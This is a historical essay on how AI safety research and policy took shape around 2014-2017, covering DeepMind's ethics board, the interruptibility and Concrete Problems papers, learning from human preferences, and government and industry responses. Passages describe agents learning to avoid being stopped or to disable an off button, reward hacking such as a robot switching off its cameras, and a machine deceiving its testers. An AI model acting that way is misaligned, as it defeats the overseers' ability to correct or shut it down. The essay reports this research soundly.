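In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk about building AGI at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference held by MIRI under its earlier name. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) describes the talk as an excuse to meet Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. DeepMind and MIRI therefore shared an early backer, though Thiel had said at the previous year's summit that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of advanced AI taking too long to arrive.

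Shane Legg, another founder, spoke most openly about the danger. In 2011 an interviewer asked him how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction. He replied that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that there was a big difference between this happening within a year of human-level AI and within a million years. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* quotes the exchange and reports that by January 2017 he was leading DeepMind's safety work.

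Hassabis hoped to manage the risks by uniting the best AI developers in a single team, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about him, *The Infinity Machine*. A team without rivals would have less reason to rush. The plan also suited Hassabis, since he would presumably have led the team.

### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press reports of the price ranged from $500 million to more than $600 million. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. The public learned of the board only through a leak to a technology news site, according to the Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017).

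The board may have had real legal power. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any core AGI technology DeepMind built under the board's control. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. Both sources were anonymous, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the contract, so outsiders can't check how strong it was.

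In 2015 the board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans there, and both later backed OpenAI. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was angry because they had used what they heard to "double-cross him". Mallaby interviewed Hassabis extensively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, so his book is good evidence of how Hassabis felt but weaker evidence of what Musk intended. Altman had proposed OpenAI to Musk by May 2015, so the meeting can't have prompted the idea unless it took place before then, though it may have made Musk keener.

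Three years after the sale, DeepMind still wouldn't say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. In 2017 the company set up a separate ethics research unit, with Bostrom and the economist Jeffrey Sachs among the outside fellows who would guide it (DeepMind, 2017). The unit studied how AI affects society, which is a different job from controlling AGI.

DeepMind's founders negotiated the ethics board during 2013, more than a year and a half before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Their concern for safety therefore can't have started with AlphaGo. It is harder to tell whether AlphaGo prompted the technical safety group, because the group's first known work appeared in 2016.

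### The first members of DeepMind's safety group

Late in 2016 DeepMind hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its safety group. Business Insider reported the hires but couldn't establish when the group had formed. The group probably existed in some form by spring 2016, since Laurent Orseau of DeepMind had co-written a paper on interrupting a learning machine by then.

Most of these people already belonged to the small network that worked on AI risk. Krakovna had co-founded FLI in 2014. Leike was a research associate at FHI, and the *FHI Annual Review 2016* records a prize-winning paper he wrote with Orseau, Marcus Hutter and another colleague. Hutter had also worked with Legg on Legg's doctorate. DeepMind could therefore hire people whose work its own staff already knew.

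### How to stop a machine without teaching it to avoid being stopped

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Orseau wrote with Stuart Armstrong of FHI, asks what happens when a person repeatedly stops a machine that is still learning. In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the job, carrying boxes is worth only ½ × 1 = 0.5 points on average, so it learns to stay indoors. A more capable machine might learn to disable its off button for the same reason.

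Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treated an interruption as a temporary, forced change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in the world like rain. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari player, assumes that the robot will take the best available action next. A similar method called Sarsa drops the maximum from the Atari player's formula and moves its estimate of an action's value towards

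*r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *a*′ is the action the robot really takes next. If a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa lowers its estimate of whatever led to the interruption. Q-learning ignores the forced action and uses the best one, so interruptions don't bias what it eventually learns. The paper proves this for Q-learning and shows that a simple change makes Sarsa safe too.

The proof assumes that the designers have already given the robot the right goal. It also assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so nothing it does can be irreversible. The robot must keep exploring too, so the button sometimes has to fail early in training, although the chance of failure shrinks towards zero. Even under these conditions, the proof guarantees good behaviour only in the long run.

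The paper extends the result to an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic, computable world. Orseau and Armstrong offered this agent as a counterexample to the claim, associated with Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent machine would resist being shut down. The example shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but nobody could build the agent because no computer can carry out its calculations.

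AlphaGo probably had little to do with the idea. In 2015, Armstrong proposed a way to compensate machines for interruptions, and researchers including MIRI's Nate Soares built on it. MIRI (2016) announced the new paper on 1 June, eleven weeks after the Lee Sedol match, and presented it as a new approach to corrigibility, a problem MIRI was already studying. The match may have helped the paper's publicity, since newspapers were already interested in DeepMind. The BBC and Newsweek covered this very technical paper, and MIRI called the coverage "often hyperbolic" in its June newsletter.

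### How "Concrete Problems" came about

Later that June, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They defined an accident as harm that results when a system does something other than what its designers intended. They described five problems and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

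| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | The goal leaves something out |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess | The goal has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object | Checking the goal costs too much |
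| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | Learning by trial and error |
| Distributional shift | Use office cleaning methods on a dangerous factory floor | New surroundings differ from training |

Simple solutions often fail. Designers could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else it might break. They could penalise every change to the room, but then the robot would try to stop people from changing anything. They could penalise only differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box.

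The paper also considers limiting the robot's power to influence its surroundings. One standard measure counts how many distinguishable outcomes a machine can bring about. By this measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives very little influence, since it has only two settings. A robot designed to reduce its influence might also smash the vase so that it could not smash it later.

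In an August 2016 interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei explained how he became interested in safety. At Baidu, he had noticed that a speech recognition system could do almost as well as a person on clear American speech but fail badly on accents or background noise. At Google, he saw the company's photo software label Black people as gorillas. In the previous year, he had also become interested in reinforcement learning, because systems that control physical things can do more damage.

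He then looked for earlier research and found it scattered across unrelated fields, much of it older than the recent progress in deep learning. He had known the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky for some time and found it thought-provoking, but he wanted to study systems that people were already building or soon would. His co-authors agreed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that discussing extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". The focus on current and near-term systems made it easier for ordinary machine learning researchers to take part, whatever they thought of superintelligence.

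The approach also had a drawback, because researchers who study only problems that current systems can show may miss dangers that appear only in much more capable ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) raised a different criticism, comparing three of the five problems with real cases to look for difficulties that such technical frameworks overlook. The cleaning robot has one owner and one clear job, which is simpler than most situations in which companies use AI.

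*Concrete Problems* opens by listing Go with computer vision, video games and self-driving cars as areas of rapid progress. Its main reasons for expecting more accidents are the promise of reinforcement learning, the trend towards more complex machines and surroundings, and the growing independence of AI systems. AlphaGo is an example of the promise of reinforcement learning, but DeepMind's Atari player had already shown it.

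### OpenAI's first safety team

Amodei left Google Brain for OpenAI in July 2016, a month after the paper appeared and seven months after OpenAI's launch. When Wiblin (2017) asked him why he had joined, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei mentioned the talented researchers and said that OpenAI was a good place to think about safety alongside current AI research.

OpenAI's founders wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement," but a year after Amodei arrived, its full-time safety team still consisted of him and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. The two made up about 4% of the laboratory's roughly 55 staff. Other colleagues supported the work, and Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems* before the team existed.

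Amodei held more moderate views than many people at MIRI. He told Wiblin there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as people got closer to building it. He still thought safety work was worthwhile, and compared it to installing a fire alarm in a building that might never burn.

Amodei also tried to use OpenAI's other projects to study safety. One of these, Universe, let a program play thousands of online games through an ordinary browser. He wanted to train a program on one racing game and see how it misbehaved in another, which would have directly tested distributional shift. But Universe proved hard to use for machine learning, and by July 2017 OpenAI was moving to a simpler design.

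### Learning from people's choices

OpenAI and DeepMind were rivals, but their safety teams soon worked together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) described a way to train a machine when nobody can write down its goal. Amodei and Legg were also among its six authors.

In Go, a program can easily tell whether it has won. Nobody knows how to write a similar score for scrambling an egg, but most people can recognise a good attempt. The method uses this ability in three steps, which run at the same time:

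1. A program tries out behaviour in a game or simulation, aiming for the highest score from a second network, called the reward predictor.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. The reward predictor adjusts its scores to fit the person's choices, which changes what the program aims for.

The predictor assumes that a person is more likely to choose a clip when its total predicted reward is higher. If the totals for two clips are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the chance that the person prefers the first is

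*P* = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

If the first clip's total is one point higher, the person is expected to choose it about 73% of the time. Elo ratings turn the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning in the same way. The full method also assumes that people choose at random 10% of the time, because even careful people make mistakes.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
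|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed, with some games as good or better |
| A backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Learned in less than an hour of human time |

The backflip is the most interesting result because the researchers had no score for it and didn't know how to write one. The method was less reliable on the Atari games. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than a standard method that used the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

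People had to give feedback throughout training. When the predictor learned only from early clips, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. This is a small example of a machine pursuing an incomplete goal. The method also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which becomes harder as it becomes more complicated.

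Christiano and colleagues cited AlphaGo as a success that had depended on a clear score, and wanted to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without one. Their work made machines more useful as well as safer, so it could also appeal to coworkers who cared mainly about capability. That probably made the research easier to do inside a company.

### Did AlphaGo drive the safety teams?

AlphaGo could have helped DeepMind's safety group by making the company richer and more respected. Hodson calls the match "a PR coup" and argues that good publicity gave DeepMind leverage with Google. DeepMind needed that leverage because it lost £282 million in 2017, a year in which it spent £200 million on staff. But even at £500,000 each, the new safety researchers Krakovna, Leike and Ortega would have cost less than 1% of that year's staff bill. AlphaGo may have protected DeepMind's overall budget, but the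 company could have afforded these three hires without it.

The researchers don't mention the match when they explain their choices. In a Future of Life Institute profile, Krakovna says she became convinced that AI safety was important during graduate school, through the rationality community, a movement of people interested in clear reasoning that grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writing. She joined DeepMind after finishing her doctorate, which is enough to explain the timing. Amodei used AlphaGo in his 2016 interview only to illustrate what a machine's goal is. He told Wiblin that he had moved from brain research to AI because AI was starting to work much better than when he began his doctorate. That is evidence that deep learning influenced his move into AI, but it doesn't explain why he worked on safety.

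Hassabis also seems to have focused on science rather than safety after the match. According to The Wire, Mallaby describes him saying in Seoul, just after AlphaGo's victory, that DeepMind could now solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape. Hassabis similarly wrote in 2026 that the win convinced him the technology was ready for scientific research.

Comparing the growth of safety staff with the growth of other staff would be a better test, but the numbers are too incomplete.

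| Laboratory | Date | All staff | Known safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | January 2017 | About 400 | Five named, including Legg and Orseau; no total available |
| OpenAI | July 2017 | About 55 | Two, with a third due |
| Google Brain | June 2016 | No figure available | Three authors of *Concrete Problems*; no separate team documented |

No earlier headcount exists for safety staff at DeepMind or Google Brain, so nobody can tell from these figures whether either group grew faster after the match. DeepMind had at least five safety staff, including Legg, who also spent much of his time on hiring and research strategy. At OpenAI, safety clearly didn't keep pace with other work in the safety team's first year, since Amodei and Christiano were still its only members.

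AlphaGo's most plausible influence was through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo was the technique's most famous success in the year Amodei became interested in the technique's risks. But the uses that worried him were in robots, self-driving cars and a system Google had recently announced for controlling power in its data centres.

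## What moved governments to study AI in 2016?

Some governments acted on AI within days or weeks of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. South Korea announced a large AI programme on 17 March 2016, two days after the last game. A committee of the British House of Commons opened an inquiry on 22 March, and the White House announced a review on 3 May. Governments can act much faster than people can found new institutions, so AlphaGo could have prompted all three. The evidence that it did is good for South Korea but weak for Britain and the United States.

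### The White House workshops

Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced the American review in a blog post. As background, he cited "a series of breakthroughs" that had brought momentum and investment to AI, according to IAPP's *White House to commence artificial intelligence workshops*. He may well have had AlphaGo in mind, since it was the most famous recent breakthrough, but the phrase fits several years of deep learning equally well. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Felten also gave a reason unrelated to games. AI systems can behave in surprising ways, and people were increasingly relying on them for advice and to operate machinery.

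The White House planned four public workshops, each with an academic or non-profit co-host, as Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) reported. The White House later added a fifth in Palo Alto.

| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
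| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects |

Dario Amodei spoke in Pittsburgh about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he and his colleagues had published that month. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI programs were so hard to understand that the best protection was extensive testing, with developers listing the bad outcomes they could think of and designing tests for each. This would catch many errors, but not the "unknown unknowns" that Thomas Dietterich had won an FLI grant to study.

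The New York workshop, called AI Now, focused on the near future. Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economist, said there that his biggest worry about AI was that the country didn't have enough of it, because productivity was growing too slowly. The organisers, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. It studies harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, rather than the risk of human extinction.

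No known document shows when the workshops were first planned. The announcement came seven weeks after the match, and the first workshop three weeks after that. A small team could perhaps have arranged the workshops in that time, but the government was already working on related subjects. The Pentagon had issued rules on autonomous weapons in 2012, and the White House had published reports on big data in 2014. On 14 January 2016, two weeks before the AlphaGo paper appeared, the Department of Transportation announced a proposal to spend $3.9 billion on automated and connected vehicles. AlphaGo could have affected when the review began, but officials had plenty of other reasons to hold one.

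Outsiders at the time also considered other explanations. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people concerned about AI risk, one reader asked whether a big news story had prompted the workshops. A reply in *White House announces a series of workshops on AI* suggested Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a series of popular articles, FLI's open letter and Elon Musk. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, mentioned recent public warnings of an "apocalyptic threat". None of these people had inside knowledge, so their comments are better evidence of how the public had heard about AI risk than of why the White House acted.

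### What officials thought about advanced AI

On 12 October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published the review's main report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council described how an intelligence explosion might leave humanity extinct or without control of its future, and noted that "influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to such fears. But it concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

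The council argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. To illustrate the safety problems, the council reproduced the list from *Concrete Problems*. The list supports this argument because some of the cleaning robot's failures, such as reward hacking, are small versions of what people feared from superintelligence. The argument is weaker for dangers that current systems don't show, because work on today's robots may teach researchers little about a machine clever enough to deceive its testers.

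The council's confidence about timing is harder to defend. A covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence in all areas within 20 years. Yet the report cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose median date of 2040 was only 24 years away. The council did warn that such forecasts were highly uncertain, recalling that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Forecasts that unreliable are also a poor basis for calling an early date very unlikely.

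Officials had asked researchers how the government could tell that AGI was getting closer. The researchers suggested three kinds of milestone:

- One system handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the ordinary cleaning in a house.
- One method does work that used to require several different methods.
- Researchers solve a specific hard problem, such as transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another more quickly.

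The council recommended monitoring such milestones at home and abroad, and asked companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one. AlphaGo doesn't fit any of these descriptions well, because it played a single game with fixed rules.

The National Science and Technology Council published a research strategy, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), alongside the report. The plan gives long-term safety more attention than the report does. A short passage on value alignment covers AI systems that might one day rewrite their own software. It calls for research on how to check whether such a system still pursues its original goals, confine it during tests, infer what its users want, and keep its values intact when it modifies itself. The plan's references include *Concrete Problems* and the research priorities behind FLI's open letter.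 Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force behind the plan, had previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so people concerned about AI risk had a direct connection to at least one of the documents.

Reactions to the main report varied. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls the result "very promising" and quotes the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. In the same paragraph as that recommendation, the council said concerns about long-term AI should have little effect on policy. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He thought AI was better compared with the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew this but didn't want to alarm the public. But if that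 were their aim, they would probably have left out the discussion of extinction.

President Obama's views were similar to the council's. *Wired* published his conversation with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, as the report came out, according to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*. Obama said he had told his national security team to worry less about machines taking over the world than about hostile people using AI to break into important systems. When Ito said AGI would need a dozen or more breakthroughs, which people could watch for, Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

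In December the administration turned to jobs. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) cites estimates that automation threatened 9% to 47% of jobs over the next decade or two. It recommends investing in AI, educating workers and strengthening support for people who lose their jobs. The highest estimate came from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, so this concern was well established before AlphaGo. The covering letter repeats October's forecast about human-level AI but changes "very unlikely" to "unlikely", though this may only reflect editing.

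### The British inquiries

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI on 22 March 2016, a week after AlphaGo's match ended, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016). The subject was a natural next step, because the committee had published a report on big data in February and the government had named robotics as a priority technology in 2013. No known record shows when the members chose the subject, so AlphaGo may still have prompted the inquiry, though it had nothing to do with robots.

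The witnesses reflect this broad remit. On 24 May the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard from Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and the AI researcher Stephen Muggleton. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 28 June lists witnesses including a specialist in educational technology, a senior partner at the accountancy firm Deloitte, and Osborne, the co-author of the 47% estimate.

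Four groups concerned about existential risk also submitted joint written evidence: the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group linked to effective altruism. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May, nine weeks after the inquiry opened, lists their submission. The three best-known groups had existed since at least 2014, which helps to explain how they could respond so quickly. Whatever prompted the inquiry, Parliament would have heard much less about existential risk if these groups hadn't already existed.

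The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on 12 October, the same day as the main White House report. The committee complained that the government had no strategy for the skills people would need or for AI's social and ethical problems, according to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). Its main proposal, summarised in HSF Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016), was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for the technology. It wanted the commission based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Tania Mathias, the acting chair, thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field.

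The government replied on 16 January 2017 but didn't create the commission. In November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a similar advisory role. The House of Lords had started its own inquiry in June 2017, fifteen months after the Lee Sedol match, by appointing a temporary committee on AI, which reported in April 2018. The Lords choose subjects for such committees from members' suggestions, so planning probably began in early 2017 or somewhat before.

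The Lords committee focused on the economy, data and ethics. It advised against a general law on AI and proposed a voluntary code, which would have denied AI any autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* urged the committee to keep an open mind about AI's long-term effects and suggested that it talk to Martin Rees, a fellow member of the Lords and a co-founder of CSER.

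### How officials used AlphaGo

The table lists what American and British officials wrote or said about Go in the autumn of 2016.

| Document or speaker | Reference to Go | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | No mention of AlphaGo | Image recognition is the example of surprising progress |
| US research plan | Go comes last in a list of human records that AI had beaten since 1997 | To show that progress was speeding up |
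| US research plan | AlphaGo, alongside IBM Watson | To show that even "superhuman" systems do only one job |
| US research plan | AlphaGo's training games would take a person hundreds of years | To argue for research on systems that learn from fewer examples |
| Barack Obama, in *Wired* | A computer that can play Go | To suggest that a program able to manipulate the stock market might be close |
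| Tania Mathias | Playing Go | To show that AI still had "narrow and specific roles" |

Mathias made her remark in a statement quoted in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. Like the American research plan, she used Go mainly to show how limited AI still was. Yudkowsky had drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the same result. Obama came closest to treating Go as a warning, but he worried about what people might do with such a program, not about losing control of it.

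None of these references gives AlphaGo as a reason for starting an inquiry. Officials may have forgotten to mention it, but they probably didn't think a board game too trivial, since *Preparing for the Future* mentions Deep Blue's chess victory and Watson's win at *Jeopardy!* The report's best example of progress is the fall in the ImageNet error rate. On this evidence, deep learning in general did more than AlphaGo to convince American officials that AI was advancing quickly.

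### South Korea's trillion won

South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, met business leaders and AI specialists on 17 March 2016, and her government announced that it would spend one trillion won, about $850 million, on AI over five years. The plan included a new research institute backed by Samsung, LG, Hyundai and other large companies. Park said the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late.

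A government can't design a five-year research programme in two days, so officials must have prepared at least part of it before the match ended. South Korea had also been funding Exobrain, a question-answering system intended to rival IBM Watson, since 2013. The match probably brought the announcement forward and may have increased the sum, but South Korean AI policy predated it.

Still, this is much better evidence of AlphaGo's influence than anything from Washington or London. President Park named the match as a reason within two days. AlphaGo had just beaten a national hero in Seoul, at a game that millions of South Koreans follow. Park concluded that her country had fallen behind in an important industry. The money was for making AI more capable, and the new institute was supposed to help South Korean companies catch up.

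### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a 2030 target of more than one trillion yuan, about $150 billion, for the value of the core AI industry. The plan promised laws, ethical standards and safety assessments, but it focused mainly on economic growth and national strength.

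Many writers describe AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, popularised the comparison in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. The comparison appeals partly because China's national AI plan appeared less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese champion, in May 2017. But that match can't have started the planning, because China's science minister, Wan Gang, had already said in March 2017 that officials were drafting a national AI plan.

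The Lee Sedol match is a more plausible cause, because it came sixteen months before the plan. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times in 2017 that Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. They were in a good position to know, although they were recalling events from more than a year earlier.

The Chinese government was already interested in AI before AlphaGo's match in March 2016. In July 2015 the State Council made it one of the priorities of "Internet Plus", a programme to spread digital technology through the economy. The Chinese Academy of Engineering began a study of national AI strategy around the end of that year. Chinese researchers were also publishing rapidly, and according to the American research plan, the United States no longer led the world in the number of journal articles on deep learning. In May 2016 Chinese ministries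 issued a three-year plan for the AI industry, which they had probably begun before the match.

The Sputnik comparison can still hold, because the United States had announced plans for its own satellite in 1955, two years before Sputnik. Sputnik led it to spend much more on work already under way and to create a new space agency. AlphaGo may similarly have turned Chinese AI policy from one part of an internet programme into a national priority. But Chinese leaders had other reasons to act, including the two American reports of October 2016, which showed that their main rival was preparing its own strategy.

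## Why did companies and professional bodies write AI principles in 2016 and 2017?

While governments studied AI in 2016, technology companies, engineers and researchers were writing their own principles for it. The table compares three of these efforts, all made public after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

| | Partnership on AI | IEEE Global Initiative | Asilomar conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who began it | Researchers at five companies | IEEE's standards association | Future of Life Institute (FLI) |
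| Earliest known planning | About autumn 2015 | Late 2015 | No date known |
| First result | Eight "tenets", September 2016 | Draft guidelines, December 2016 | 23 principles, January 2017 |
| Binding on anyone? | No | No | No |

### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit to recommend best practices for AI and improve public understanding of it. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) traces it to conversations among the companies' research scientists over the previous year or so, and reports that informal talks about a non-profit began sometime in 2016. An IBM executive, Guruduth Banavar, said they had been talking informally "for many years", according to WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The idea of a non-profit could therefore have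 come before or after the Lee Sedol match, but the scientists' conversations had begun by about autumn 2015, when very few people knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who co-chaired the Partnership with DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, talked mostly about problems that AI already had. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016), he described programs that learn from biased data, and whose designers may not notice the bias until someone points out a bad decision. He also imagined a doctor whose software flags a patient as likely to return to hospital but can't explain why. Companies had several recent failures to learn from. A Microsoft chatbot had posted offensive messages on Twitter, and a Tesla driver had died when the car's autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky.

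The companies were also worried that regulators might write rules for AI. The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* reported this as one of the industry's main concerns four weeks before the launch. The organisers wanted a "self-policing organization" modelled on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and campaign groups work together on privacy and free expression. But Horvitz and Suleyman told journalists that the new body wouldn't penalise members that broke its principles, according to Quartz.

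In the eight principles, which appear in Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, the members promised to spread AI's benefits widely, make AI systems understandable and oppose uses that would violate human rights. Horvitz sensed that lawyers at other companies were checking what the words might mean for business, though he didn't think anyone saw the final text as a compromise. Partnership on AI's *About Us* lists six themes for the work:

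- AI in safety-critical areas, such as healthcare and transport
- Fairness, transparency and accountability
- Jobs and the economy
- Collaboration between people and AI systems
- AI's influence on society
- AI for the public good

None of these is about superintelligence. But Quartz listed a superintelligence bent on world domination, along with job losses and extreme inequality, among the public fears that the companies hoped to head off. AI risk therefore mattered to the companies at least partly because it frightened their customers. Some of the founders had a more direct interest in it. Horvitz and Suleyman had both helped to organise FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and IBM's representative, Francesca Rossi, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*).

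The companies gave up half the seats on the board. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that the board would have ten members, one from each of the five companies and the rest from universities and non-profits. Apple joined as another founding company in early 2017, and six non-profit directors joined that year. Grants and companies' membership dues fund the Partnership, so the companies could still have a good deal of influence without a majority.

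### IEEE's draft guidelines

IEEE, the engineers' professional body, launched its Global Initiative on the ethics of AI in April 2016. Newman (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, dates the first discussions to late 2015, so the Lee Sedol match, held weeks before the launch, can't have prompted them. Newman, a director of IEEE's standards association, explained that the organisers wanted to get beyond both fear and uncritical admiration of intelligent machines, and that they expected attention to ethics to help innovation by making people less afraid.

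Engineers had been discussing the ethics of robots for years. The British roboticist Alan Winfield, who co-chaired one of IEEE's committees, wrote in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) that a European network had produced a roadmap for robot ethics in 2006. He was keen to join IEEE's effort because most others had been national, while IEEE had members around the world and its standards association had already produced the Wi-Fi standard.

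More than 100 volunteers wrote IEEE's guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). They formed eight committees, and each wrote a section setting out problems and "candidate recommendations". One committee dealt with the safety of AGI and superintelligence, while others covered subjects such as personal data, autonomous weapons and law. *Ethically Aligned Standards* (Havens, 2017) describes the guidelines as a practical guide to more than eighty specific issues, not a professional code of ethics. IEEE published them as a draft on 13 December 2016 and invited public comments until March 2017.

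The volunteers also proposed technical standards, which IEEE numbered from 7000 upwards. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process for designing a system. The designers work out whom the system will affect, ask what those people value, and turn the answers into requirements that they can trace through the finished design. IEEE 7001, from the same year, defines levels of transparency for assessing how well a machine's behaviour can be explained to its users or to accident investigators. Companies can ignore these standards, but a customer can write a standard into a contract and a government can refer to it in a law, so standards can become binding much more easily than general principles.

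### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second big conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and called it a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. It began with a two-day workshop for researchers who had won FLI's grants, so FLI would have had a reason to bring people together again even if AlphaGo had lost. Researchers, lawyers, economists and philosophers then met for two and a half days.

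FLI wanted to find out whether people in AI shared a vision for it. According to Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers developed the principles in four steps:

1. They reviewed reports on AI, listed the opinions they found and merged overlapping ones into draft principles.
2. They surveyed the people who were coming to the conference and revised the list substantially.
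3. Small groups at the conference discussed the drafts, added new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one.
4. All the attendees said which versions they supported, and FLI kept only principles with the support of at least 90%.

*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post, gives one attendee's account of the debates. He thought most of the draft principles were "generic platitudes" and found it funny to watch brilliant people argue about them. The discussion at his own table, led by a Harvard philosophy professor, was calm, but he heard that people at other tables had almost come to blows.

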